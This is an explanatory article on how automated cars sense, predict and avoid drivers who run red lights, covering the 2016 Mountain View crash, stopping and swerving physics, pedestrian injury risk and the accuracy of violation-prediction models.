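# How automated cars detect and avoid rule-breaking road users in city traffic, and what human takeover changes

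## What does an automated car do when someone else breaks the rules?

An automated car uses hardware and software to steer, brake and accelerate, either alone or while a person supervises. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and automated cars have since shared public streets with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Some of these people break traffic law by entering junctions on red, stepping out from behind parked vans or swerving across lanes. Even a car that follows every rule has to detect them, estimate where they are heading and avoid them, often within a second or two. If someone is at the wheel, they may reach for the controls in that time, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much the software did and how much the person did.

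### The driving loop

Engineers usually describe the driving software as a loop of five steps, which repeats many times a second:

- Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar (an instrument that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings and hand on images, echoes and clouds of measured points.
- Tracking: the software groups these measurements into objects, matches each object with its own earlier position, and hands on a list of road users with their type, place, speed and heading.
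- Prediction: for every road user on the list the software estimates where that road user may go in the next few seconds, and hands on one or more possible paths, often with a probability for each.
- Planning: the software compares the manoeuvres open to the car with those possible paths and hands on a trajectory, meaning a route with a speed for each point along it.
- Control: the software turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, brakes and motor, and the car's new position feeds into the next round of sensing.

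Waymo (2017), the company that grew out of Google's project, described much the same sequence in an early safety report. Its sensors scanned for objects up to 300 metres away and read traffic lights and temporary stop signs, and its software predicted what each object would do before planning a path. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these steps, which does the same work but makes it harder for outsiders to tell which step failed.

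Sensor range is seldom the problem in a city, because a van at 30 mph (48 km/h) needs about 22 seconds to cover 300 metres. A more common problem is occlusion, where buildings, trees and trucks hide road users until they are close. Prediction is also difficult, because a driver who is going to run a red light looks, for most of the approach, like a driver who is going to stop. Errors in one step also affect the steps that follow. If tracking underestimates the van's speed, the prediction will be that the van stops at the line, and the planner will not brake when the automated car has a green light.

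A clip from Phoenix, posted in June 2022 by Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, shows the loop working. *Watch Waymo avoid a truck running a red light* (Wessling, 2022) describes a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat approaching a junction on green. As the car enters, its sensors detect a truck coming from the right against the signal, and the car slows to a stop while the truck goes through. The clip is good evidence that the loop can handle a red-light runner, but because an executive chose it for publication, it doesn't show how often the loop does so.

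### Who can take control

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The most important distinction here is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, supervised driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and stay ready to act. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set conditions without anyone watching the road. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to resume driving. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, and a Level 5 system would do so wherever a human could drive.

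The levels describe what a system is designed to do and don't specify who is in the car. In the Phoenix clip, nobody could have taken over from inside. Companies that are still testing an ADS often use a safety driver, a trained employee who watches the road and takes control when needed, even though the finished product is not supposed to require one. A private owner using Level 2 assistance on an ordinary trip has the same duty to watch the road, usually without the training. Tesla's Autopilot, which was engaged in a fatal Model S crash in 2016, is a Level 2 system.

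Depending on the company, remote operators may only advise the car's software or may also steer the car over a data link. In a 2023 memo to manufacturers, *AV Incident Reporting Email Address*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked companies to report, among other things, incidents in which a car reaches a "minimal risk condition" (normally a safe stop) and a remote operator receives a call. This arrangement suits a car stuck behind a fire engine but is of little use when a van is two seconds away.

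Google's early records classed a car as being in one of two modes. Its monthly report for January 2016 (Google, 2016) defined "autonomous mode" as the software driving while the test driver does not touch the manual controls, and "manual mode" as the test driver driving. Under these definitions, a car can switch from autonomous to manual mode half a second before an impact, after the software has begun to brake.

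### Initiator and responder

A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction. Researchers who study collisions often distinguish between the initiator, whose action creates the conflict, and the responder, who has to react. If a driver runs a red light, that driver is the initiator, and the driver crossing on green is the responder.

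The roles do not determine who is to blame. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing may have every right to be there and still be the initiator if the car's sensors could not have detected her earlier. The roles are also not tied to one kind of vehicle. By September 2016, Google's self-driving cars had been in around two dozen accidents and were at fault in only one, a collision with a bus, according to The Guardian's *Google's self-driving car in broadside collision after other car jumps red light* (2016).

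Obeying the rules keeps a car from becoming the initiator through its own violations, but it protects the car much less as the responder, because a green light gives priority without physically stopping cross traffic. Sometimes the responder can do almost nothing to avoid a crash, because it is stationary with traffic around it and has little room to move. In a crash report from Los Angeles, Waymo described one of its cars waiting first in line at a red light on the evening of 20 December 2024. An SUV travelling in an oncoming lane ran the light, hit a passenger car, swerved narrowly past a pedestrian and then struck the front of the Waymo and a stationary pickup.

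Most conflicts leave more room than that, so a good response can prevent the collision or make it less severe. Developers therefore test the car's responses separately. Waymo (2022) described staging scenes on a closed track, such as a pedestrian breaking away from a group into the car's path. Its engineers record each scene, then change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation to make it more likely that the car needs an urgent evasive manoeuvre.

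### How common red-light running is

*Red light running*, by Hu at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counts any entry into a junction after the signal has turned red as a violation. A driver already waiting inside the junction to turn left when the light changes is not a red-light runner, but a driver who turns right on red without first coming to a complete stop may be.

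In 2024, the latest year with US figures, crashes that involved red-light running killed 1,119 people and injured more than 141,000, according to IIHS numbers cited in Verra Mobility's *Beyond Red Light Cameras* and by NovoaGlobal (2026). Both companies sell red-light cameras and gain from alarming figures, but these are close to Hu's figures for 2023, 1,086 deaths and more than 135,000 injuries. Deaths have risen steeply from 711 in 2014, according to IIHS numbers cited by Verra Mobility (2026).

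IIHS is not a government agency. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, counted 39,254 traffic deaths in total in 2024 (*Children*, 2026), so red-light running was involved in roughly 3 per cent of them. In federal crash data, deaths are an actual count but injuries are an estimate, and the injury figure for red-light running calls for the same caution.

Half of the people killed in red-light-running crashes in 2023 were pedestrians, cyclists and occupants of other vehicles hit by the runners. These are the responders, and a car on green can easily become one. Hu cites a study of five busy junctions in Fairfax, Virginia, where a motorist ran a red light at each junction every 20 minutes on average, and another of 19 junctions in four states, with 3.2 violations per hour at each. Both date from 2003 or earlier and covered places without cameras, so their rates may not apply to a given city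 today. They still suggest that a fleet working in city traffic all day will routinely meet red-light runners. In fatal crashes between vehicles, the runners were also more likely than the other drivers to be speeding or drunk, which leaves the responder less time and makes the runner less likely to correct the mistake.

### The Mountain View crash of 2016

At about 1.30pm on Friday 23 September 2016, one of Google's Lexus SUVs was driving north on Phyllis Avenue in Mountain View, California, with a test driver at the wheel. Another vehicle was heading west on El Camino Real, according to the police account in IBTimes UK's *Google's self-driving car involved in another crash*. That vehicle, a van with a battery company's markings, ran a red light and hit the passenger side of the Lexus. The crash caved in the front and rear doors and set off the airbags, and the Lexus was taken away on a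 flatbed truck.

*Google Self-Driving Car in Serious Crash in Mountain View* (Morris, 2016) quotes a Google statement that the Lexus had had a green light for at least six seconds when it entered the junction. If so, the van's signal had been red for at least as long, so its driver had not misjudged a late yellow, and pausing briefly after the light turned green would not have helped the Lexus.

Early reports disagreed about who braked. The Guardian reported that the car braked automatically and the person then braked too. CleanTechnica's *Google Not At Fault In Recent Self-Driving Car Crash In California*, relaying the motoring site Autoblog, mentioned only the human's braking and said it came too late. The Next Web's *Google’s self-driving car has been involved in its worst crash yet* (2016) also reported that the test driver braked a little too slowly. Several outlets also reported that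 the car was driving itself when it crashed.

Google's own monthly report followed on 6 October, and Quartz's *Google’s latest self-driving car crash landed its test driver in the hospital* reprinted the passage. According to the report, the software detected the van approaching at 30 mph, predicted that it would run the light, and began to brake. The test driver then took manual control. "Immediately thereafter" the van, traveling at 30 mph, hit the right side of the Lexus, which was moving at 22 mph (35 km/h). The test driver went voluntarily to a hospital, where staff examined and released him.

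The October account is the most detailed, and it agrees with The Guardian's. The reports that mention only the human driver omit the car's braking but do not contradict it. The accounts do conflict on who was in control at the moment of impact, since a car is no longer driving itself once its driver has disengaged the automation. The simplest explanation is that the early statements described how the Lexus had approached the junction. Still, the sequence of events depends on Google's own account. California's motor vehicle department collected such reports, but a spokesperson said in Government Technology's *California DMV Creates First Public Data Set on Driverless Car Crashes* that it could not take a stance on cause or fault.

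If Google's account is right, the car predicted the violation before the van entered the junction. It is unclear how long before, because the published text fits half a second of warning and three seconds equally well. Morris asked more broadly how much responsibility automated cars should bear for anticipating human drivers' errors. In this case, he said nobody could lay much blame on Google's system.

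The passage that Quartz reprinted does not show whether the Lexus could have avoided the van, because it gives neither the car's speed before braking nor its distance from the van's path. The van was doing 30 mph both when the software detected it and when it hit, so on these figures its driver never slowed, and only the Lexus could have prevented the collision. In one second the van covered about 13 metres, and the Lexus, at its impact speed, about 10. Business Insider's *One of Google's self-driving cars got into an accident* (2016) said it was unclear why a car that had sensed the danger could not avoid it on its own. Google (2016) had written of collisions in general that "sometimes it's impossible to overcome the realities of speed and distance" in its monthly report for April that year.

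The test driver's braking may also have affected the outcome. Quartz read Google's wording as a hint that the driver may have interfered with the car's ability to avoid the collision, and noted that Google did not comment on whether the driver had responded appropriately. The van hit the Lexus's doors, so the car was already across its path, but the damage doesn't show whether the braking mattered. Harder or earlier braking might have stopped the Lexus short of the van, and lighter braking might have let it get clear.

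Google could investigate this with a counterfactual simulation, a computer replay of a real event with one thing changed. It had used one for a crash a month earlier, on 20 August, on Shoreline Boulevard in the same city. A Lexus had begun to brake for a pedestrian on a crossing when the test driver took over and braked as well, and a car changing lanes hit the Lexus from behind. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016), in the simulation without the takeover, the Lexus braked slightly more gently and stopped safely, a little closer to the crossing. The company still called its driver "100% correct" and said there was no way to know whether the gentler stop would have prevented the rear impact, since that depended on the driver behind.

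## How much time and room does it take to avoid a collision?

Speed, distance, response time and tyre grip determine whether a car like the Lexus in Mountain View can stop before it reaches another vehicle's path.

### Stopping distance

A car keeps its full speed during the response time, which is the delay between the first evidence of a conflict and the start of braking. At speed *v* and response time *t*, it covers *v* × *t* before anything happens. Its speed then drops by the deceleration *a* every second, so it needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is half of *v*, which makes the braking distance *v*²/2*a*. Together:

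stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/2*a*

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) puts an automated car's delay from sensor to brakes at 0.3 seconds and its hardest possible braking at 10 m/s². A study from the parts maker Bosch, *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (Zimmermann, Llatser et al., 2025), assumed 9 m/s². Assuming braking of 8 m/s² is therefore slightly cautious for a dry road.

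The simple formula assumes the brakes reach full force at once. Zimmermann's team added a term for the build-up, which takes 0.2 seconds at their settings. They also used delays of 0.2 seconds for detection and 0.12 seconds for the brakes. Their version gives a stopping distance of 20.2 m for a car at 35 mph (56 km/h). The simple formula, with a 0.3-second delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², gives 20.0 m, so using it makes little difference.

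### A car on green and a car that may not stop

Suppose an automated car approaches a green light at 35 mph while another car approaches the same junction from the side at 45 mph (72 km/h). The automated car travels 4.7 m before it brakes and 15.3 m while braking, so it needs about 20 m and 2.3 seconds to stop. In that time, the crossing car covers about 45 m.

To be stopped when the other car arrives, the automated car has to start responding while the other is still 45 m away. From there, the other driver could still stop by braking at 4.5 m/s², which is firm but well within what tyres can do on a dry road. The automated car therefore has to brake before the violation is certain, and will sometimes brake for a driver who would have stopped anyway. How often this happens depends on how well its software predicts violations.

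However, stopping before the collision point is a stricter requirement than avoiding the collision. If both cars would reach that point at the same moment, an automated car travelling at 35 mph can stop short of it if it starts responding at least 20 m away, at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.3 seconds. The crossing car is then 26 m from the point, and its driver would have to brake at 7.9 m/s² to stop in time. A violation is almost certain by then, but the automated car has no margin left for a damp patch or slow detection.

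A human driver takes longer to respond. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a response time of 1.5 seconds, a round figure used for illustration because measured human response times vary with the situation.

| | 0.3 s response | 1.5 s response |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to stop from 35 mph | 20 m | 39 m |
| Time to stop | 2.3 s | 3.5 s |
| Distance the crossing car covers in that time | 45 m | 70 m |
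| Braking that would still stop the crossing car from there | 4.5 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| Latest TTC for stopping short of a shared spot | 1.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Crossing car's distance from the spot at that TTC | 26 m | 50 m |
| Braking that would still stop the crossing car then | 7.9 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |

The human driver travels an extra 19 m before the brakes come on. At the last moment when the human can react in time to stop, the crossing car could also still stop with moderate braking. The human therefore has to act on much weaker evidence of a violation than the automated car does, and waiting until the violation is obvious leaves too little room to stop.

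A car that starts braking earlier can also brake more gently. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 35 crossing layouts in which buildings or parked cars hid the other vehicle, with the braking car starting at 20 to 60 km/h. Emergency braking at 9 m/s², triggered only when the car's own sensors detected the other vehicle, avoided between 39 and 64 per cent of the crashes, depending on the sensors. When a radio message revealed the hidden vehicle and the car began braking at just 4 m/s² up to 2 seconds before impact, with emergency braking still available, it avoided all of them. When the limit was 1.25 seconds instead of 2, it avoided between 87 and 92 per cent. Two seconds of braking at 4 m/s² put a moving car roughly 7 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which is often enough to let the other vehicle pass in front. The simulation assumed reliable radio contact and left out false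 alarms, which would become more common the earlier a car brakes.

### When steering needs less room than braking

To work out the time for a swerve, take the sideways distance that the car has to move, *y*, and the sideways acceleration its tyres and balance allow, *a*ₗ. From rest, constant acceleration produces a shift of half the acceleration times the time squared. Solving for the time gives:

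time to move sideways = √(2*y*/*a*ₗ)

Kaul and colleagues use the same relation and cap the sideways acceleration at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, to keep the car from rolling over. If two cars 1.8 m wide are exactly in line, one must move 2.3 m sideways to pass the other with half a metre between them. At 5 m/s², this move takes 0.96 seconds, or 1.26 seconds with the 0.3-second delay.

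Under the swerving formula, a swerve takes the same time at any speed, so the distance the car travels during it grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 20 mph (32 km/h), a car facing a stationary obstacle can stop in 8 m but needs 11 m to steer round it. At 35 mph, either manoeuvre takes about 20 m. At 70 mph (113 km/h), stopping takes 71 m and steering takes 39 m.

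Older figures in Auto123's *Evasive action or emergency stop* fit this pattern. In a supplier's simulations, a car at 100 km/h had to start braking about 40 m from an obstacle but could start steering about 30 per cent closer. On a wet road with half the grip, the steering distance was as little as half the braking distance. This matches the formulas, in which halving the grip doubles the braking distance but lengthens the swerve only by a factor of the square root of two, so the steering distance drops from 70 per cent of the braking distance to about 50 per cent.

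A wet road makes both braking and steering harder. If rain halves how hard the car can brake and swerve, at 35 mph it needs 35 m to stop and 26 m to steer clear. Braking and turning also share the same tyre grip, so a car braking as hard as it can has little left for turning.

The swerving formula also underestimates the time and room needed on a city street, because it covers only the motion up to the point where the car clears the obstacle. By then the car is moving sideways at almost 5 m/s, and stopping that motion takes another 2.3 m of width and nearly a second. The whole swerve takes the car 4.6 m sideways, more than the width of a normal traffic lane. If only 2.3 m are free, the car has to start straightening halfway across, and the swerve takes 1.36 seconds plus the delay. Steering then needs less distance than braking only above about 48 mph (78 km/h), which is faster than most city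 traffic.

Steering adds a further delay because the wheels take time to turn. In *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022) limited the steering rate to the maximum a human can achieve. Their software generated a set of swerves and discarded any that left the free road surface or crossed the predicted path of another road user. In a city, this check may rule out every swerve, because the next lane may hold a cyclist or an oncoming bus and there may be people on the pavement.

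According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, emergency steering mainly helps with stationary or slow-moving obstacles, but it can also help when a pedestrian or cyclist appears from behind an obstruction and the car no longer has room to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers almost 2 m in the 1.26 seconds it takes to steer clear, so a car that swerves in the direction the pedestrian is walking must move nearly twice as far sideways as it would for a stationary one. Swerving behind the pedestrian takes less sideways movement but fails if the person notices the car and steps back. Braking keeps the car in its lane and slows it whatever the pedestrian does.

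### When braking leaves the car in the way

Braking also has a weakness at junctions, because slowing down can keep the automated car in a crossing car's path for longer. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 35 mph and is 15 m from the path of a crossing car, which is travelling at 45 mph and will reach the point where their paths cross in 1.5 seconds. Both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. If the automated car keeps its speed, its rear bumper leaves the crossing car's path after about 1.4 seconds, and the other car passes behind it with just under 3 m to spare.

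If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² after the usual 0.3 seconds, it cannot stop within 15 m. When the crossing car arrives, the front of the automated car is 2.7 m into its path and moving at 22 km/h, so the crossing car hits it in the side. Without braking, the two cars would have narrowly missed each other. The same braking would have avoided the collision if the automated car had been 5 m further back.

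The planner therefore has to work out where the car will be when the other road user arrives. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) explains that a car approaching a crossing pedestrian can speed up and pass before the pedestrian reaches its path, or slow down and pass after the pedestrian has crossed it. For some timings neither option works, and a conflict is unavoidable.

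Speeding up rarely gains much. In the example, accelerating at 3 m/s² after the delay would clear the path less than a tenth of a second sooner. It can still help when steering reaches its limit. *Dodging the Moose* (2026) reports campus tests of a real vehicle with a target speed of 7 m/s (25 km/h), in which the planning software had to speed the vehicle up to get round an obstacle because steering alone could not guarantee a safe path. The obstacle was stationary and the speeds were low, so the tests are weak evidence for what would happen at a junction with fast cross traffic.

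### Why a slower impact matters

When a collision can't be avoided, braking still lowers the residual impact speed, the speed at which the car hits after its evasive manoeuvre. If an obstacle appears at distance *D*, and the car has time to start braking but not to stop, the stopping formula gives:

residual impact speed = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *v* × *t*))

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the car brakes over the last 10 m and hits the pedestrian at 20 mph. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at 35 mph, before the brakes come on. At 25 mph and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the car would stop almost 4 m short of the pedestrian.

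IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) reports that a pedestrian struck at 20 mph has an 18 per cent chance of a serious injury and a 1 per cent chance of dying. At 35 mph, those chances rise to 67 and 19 per cent. The 1.2-second difference in response time therefore multiplies the risk of death by almost twenty, even though the car hits the pedestrian in both cases.

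The figures come from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, who analysed 202 US crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. They fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near certainty. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for the sample, and with speed *s* in km/h, it is approximately:

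chance of serious or fatal injury = 1 / (1 + e^(0.46 − 0.091(*s* − 42.8)))

The risk reaches 10 per cent at an impact speed of 24 km/h (15 mph) and 50 per cent at 49 km/h (30 mph). Crash databases over-represent severe cases, so Monfort and Mueller weighted their data to match national figures. The sample is small, and investigators estimated many of the impact speeds from evidence at the scene, so the steep rise in risk is much better supported than any single percentage.

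A pedestrian's risk of serious injury also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. Between 15 and 35 mph, the risk rises from 9 to 52 per cent for a car of median height and from 11 to 91 per cent for a median pickup, according to IIHS. A tall bonnet strikes an adult higher on the body and is more likely to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over.

When a car is hit from the side, the risk to the people inside also depends on where it is hit. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted curves to German crash records and counted an injury as severe if it required a hospital stay. At 60 km/h, about 30 per cent of impacts into the middle third of a car, where people sit, caused severe or fatal injury, compared with less than 20 per cent for the front or rear third. For a cyclist, the figure was almost 80 per cent. The records left out crashes without injuries, so these risks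 are probably a little too high. Still, braking or steering that comes too late to prevent a crash can reduce the harm by moving the impact away from the doors.

### What steering added at a simulated T-junction

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, April 2026, not yet peer reviewed) combines these limits. In its scenario, a large truck moving at 10 km/h blocks the main road at a suburban T-junction as an automated car approaches at 30 to 72 km/h. The car's planning software builds a branching tree of possible paths and looks for one that gets past the truck or stops before it. If none exists, it looks for the least damaging impact.

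The study ran 1,880 simulations with different speeds, times to collision and levels of grip. Its main comparison uses the 1,165 finely spaced runs on a dry road. Emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 45 per cent of them, and strategies that included steering avoided it in 81 per cent. Steering also lowered the mean residual impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 km/h with a controlled skid, or 9.3 km/h with an ordinary swerve.

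Time to collision (TTC) made the greatest difference to whether the car avoided a crash. At a TTC of 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy avoided more than 27 per cent of collisions, while above 1.3 seconds the steering strategies avoided all of them. At a TTC of 1 second, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed when the road had less than 30 per cent of the grip of a dry one, as on ice. The success of steering also depended on the width of the gap beside the truck, and in a set of just eight runs the car never got through the narrow gap.

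These percentages come from a grid of test conditions, each counted equally, so they are not estimates of how many real collisions steering would prevent. They also don't quite match the study's own breakdown by TTC, which gives about 70 per cent avoidance for the steering strategies, instead of 81, when weighted by the number of runs. If the average collision speeds count every avoided collision as zero, the crashes that remained after steering happened at about 47 km/h on average, against 34 km/h for those that remained after braking. Steering would then have prevented many of the slower crashes and left the fast ones.

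A larger problem is that Arab and colleagues explicitly assume the car always perceives the hazard. Their dividing line for a controlled stop comes from the braking formula, with no response time included. If the car needed 0.3 seconds to detect the truck and start a manoeuvre, a TTC of 1.0 second would leave 0.7 seconds of usable time, which is in the range where most attempts failed.

A longer perception failure means the car must brake much harder. A car at 35 mph that detects a stationary obstacle at 40 m can stop with 3.5 m/s² of braking, after the 0.3-second delay. If it detects the obstacle one second later, it needs 6.2 m/s². If it detects it 1.5 seconds later, it needs 10.3 m/s², which is more than the limit that Kaul and colleagues set for any car.

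Such misses occur in practice, at least with research software. Kaul and colleagues ran three detection systems on recorded city drives. In one case, the software missed a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane for 38 consecutive frames, or about 19 seconds. At the worst moment, avoiding it by braking would have taken the full 10 m/s², while steering past it would have taken a gentle sideways acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s². A planner could choose to steer past the vehicle only if the software had detected it. Most misses were harmless. In one of the two datasets, between 70 and 84 per cent of the missed objects required only mild braking or none.

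Crossing traffic also appears to be the hardest case for a backup system. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an independent monitor that brakes if the main driving software fails to. In simulation, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts with a braking vehicle ahead. It braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions with crossing road users and missed the other 24 per cent. The monitor brakes only after several consecutive scans give the same result, which keeps false alarms rare but takes time that may not be available in a crossing conflict.

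## How does an automated car tell that someone is about to run a red light?

An automated car with a green light often has to decide whether to brake for a crossing driver who could still stop. Its software uses the other vehicle's motion and the signal that driver faces to estimate the chance that the driver will run a red light.

### Measuring the approach

Radar measures another vehicle's speed directly, lidar measures its position many times a second, and cameras can detect its brake lights. Deceleration takes the longest to determine. A driver braking at 2 m/s² has slowed by only 0.6 m/s (a little over 1 mph) after 0.3 seconds, and a small sensor error can hide a change of that size.

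The car's cameras usually can't see the other driver's signal, because traffic lights face the traffic they control. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71.7 per cent of signal states were missing or unknown in more than 360,000 nine-second recordings from junctions with traffic lights. The car can infer most of the missing states from its own signal and a map. US signal controllers allow only certain combinations of green lights, ten at a typical four-way junction, so if the car has a green light to go straight on, the cross traffic has red. Oncoming traffic is harder to judge, because it may have red or green.

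Yan's team also used the motion of other vehicles to infer the signal, since cars that cross the stop line at speed probably have a green light. In simulations where the true signal was known, the method was right more than 96 per cent of the time. On the Waymo recordings, it cut the estimated rate of red-light running from 15.7 to 2.9 per cent, so most of the apparent violations came from wrong signal labels. The method suits recordings because it uses motion from one second before and after each moment. Using it in a moving car would be risky, because a driver running a red light would count as evidence that the light is green.

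From the other vehicle's speed *v* and its distance *d* to the stop line, the software can work out how hard its driver would have to brake:

braking needed = *v*²/2*d*

To stop at the line from 45 mph (72 km/h), a driver must brake at 2.5 m/s² from 80 m away, 3.4 m/s² from 60 m and 5.1 m/s² from 40 m. Stopping from 20 m takes 10 m/s², about the most any car can manage. Traffic engineers commonly assume braking of about 3 m/s² when they time yellow lights, so a driver still going 45 mph at 40 m from the line probably won't stop.

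Further from the stop line, a driver who will stop and one who will run the light may be moving in the same way. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the "dilemma zone", where a driver who sees the light turn yellow is too close to stop comfortably and too far away to clear the junction in time. Researchers also define it as the range in which 10 to 90 per cent of drivers stop. One estimate puts this range at 2.5 to 5.5 seconds from the line, or 50 to 110 m at 45 mph.

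*The Potential Safety Benefits of a V2X-Enabled Red Light Running ADAS* (Milligan, 2026) cites a 2006 US study of junctions with red-light cameras, in which more than half of the violations happened within half a second of the light turning red and 94.2 per cent within two seconds. The van in Mountain View was unusually late by comparison, as its light had been red for at least six seconds. The paper also cites 166 red-light-running crashes from a study that recorded people driving their own cars. In 52 per cent of them the driver had tried to beat the light, in 31 per cent had deliberately ignored it, and in 16 per cent had apparently not seen it. A driver trying to beat the light may speed up, which sensors can detect, but one who has not seen it may hold a steady speed, just like a driver who plans to brake late.

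### Several possible paths

Prediction software might give a van 70 m from the stop line a 97 per cent chance of stopping, a 2 per cent chance of turning right and a 1 per cent chance of driving straight through. The model in *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) takes the state of the traffic light as an input. Its predictions include drivers who speed up as a green light runs out or start to move in the last second of red.

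*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that traffic rules help to narrow the set of plausible paths. But if the rules are applied too strictly, they exclude the path of a driver who runs a red light. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), many traditional prediction models implicitly assume that other drivers obey the law. The survey describes an alternative in which researchers wrote traffic rules as formulas that score how well a vehicle is satisfying each rule, then trained a neural network to recognise from these scores when a vehicle was likely to break a rule soon.

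The usual scores for prediction models can hide this weakness. They measure the distance between predicted and actual paths, and *IntTrajSim* (2025) points out that such scores don't account for red-light violations. If 999 drivers in 1,000 stop, a model that always predicts a stop gets an excellent average score. A common variant counts only the closest of several predicted paths, so a model can score well even if it gave that path far too low a probability.

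### When braking is worth it

Let *p* be the probability that the other driver runs the light and that a collision follows unless the automated car brakes. If the car brakes and the other driver stops after all, the braking was needless and has a cost *c*, which covers delay, discomfort and the risk that someone hits the car from behind. If the car does not brake and the other driver runs the light, the cost is *C*, that of a collision that braking would have prevented. The expected cost of braking is (1 − *p*) × *c*, and the expected cost of not braking is *p* × *C*. Braking is the better choice when *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

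*p* > *c*/(*C* + *c*)

With *c* = 1 and *C* = 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. At exactly that probability, the car would brake needlessly 500 times for every collision it prevented, and braking would be no better or worse than not braking under the formula.

The table below shows what this means for a crossing car doing 45 mph that has not begun to brake. It assumes that 1 driver in 1,000 runs the light and that 95 per cent of them do not brake. The shares of law-abiding drivers who have not yet braked are also assumed, for illustration.

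| Distance to the stop line | 80 m | 60 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left at steady speed | 4 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| Braking needed to stop | 2.5 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
| Law-abiding drivers not yet braking (assumed) | 30% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Probability of a violation | 0.3% | 1.9% | 49% |
| Needless brakings per violator | 315 | 53 | 1 |

If every violation led to a collision, a threshold of 0.2 per cent would make the car brake for almost a third of the cross traffic while those vehicles were still 80 m away, so few people would want to ride in it or drive behind it.

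The formula, however, compares braking now with never braking. A car that can still stop half a second later can also wait for better evidence. In the earlier stopping example, an automated car at 35 mph had to respond before the crossing car came within 45 m of the collision point. If the stop line is 10 m before that point, the crossing car is then 35 m from the line, so the automated car can wait for the evidence available when the crossing car is 40 m from the line. With a slower response time of 1.5 seconds, it had to respond by 70 m from the collision point, or 60 m from the line, where braking would be unnecessary about 53 times out of 54. On these assumptions, a faster response greatly reduces false alarms.

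Timing also matters, because many violators pass well before or after the automated car. If only one violation in ten would lead to a collision, braking is worthwhile only when the probability of a violation reaches about 2 per cent. The downside of braking or waiting, *c*, also varies. If *c* is 10 instead of 1 for hard braking in front of a close follower, the threshold for *p* rises to 2 per cent. If *c* is only 0.1 for a short wait at the stop line, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent.

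The car's estimate of the probability that someone will run a red light must be accurate even when that probability is very low. To check an estimate of 0.2 per cent, engineers would need data on thousands of comparable approaches to a traffic light, since 500 would include only one violation on average.

### How accurate the predictions are

Published tests of red-light prediction are small. *Prediction of Drivers' Red-Light Running Behaviour in Connected Vehicle Environments* (Komol, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2024) used data from 355 vehicles in Ipswich, Australia, that broadcast their own motion near 29 junctions. The cleaned data contained only 40 violations, which the study combined with 460 lawful stops. The model with the highest overall accuracy used one second of data from each car, made its prediction 30 m before the stop line and was right 73.55 per cent of the time. Only 10 of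 the 125 test cases were violations, so always predicting a stop would have been right 92 per cent of the time but missed every violation. Another model caught about 90 per cent of the violators from 20 m away, but that figure is very uncertain because there were so few cases.

Wei and colleagues used data from the three seconds before a light turned yellow to predict whether a driver would stop or go. Their model was right in 93.26 per cent of test cases in a driving simulator. Trained on simulator data alone, it was right in 84.88 per cent of 172 approaches in a real car. Only six drivers took part in the real-car test, on a dead-end road with a traffic light mounted inside the car. In another comparison, which left some simulator runs out of the training data, accuracy on real driving was only 70.93 per cent.

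The model's accuracy also varied by driver, from 66 to 100 per cent, when Wei's team tested it on simulator drivers whose approaches it had not trained on. It was least accurate for a driver who stopped about as often as they went. In these tests, the model had a profile of each driver's past behaviour, which an automated car would not normally have for a stranger. A correct "go" prediction also does not necessarily mean that the driver will run a red light, because many drivers who continue on yellow enter the junction legally.

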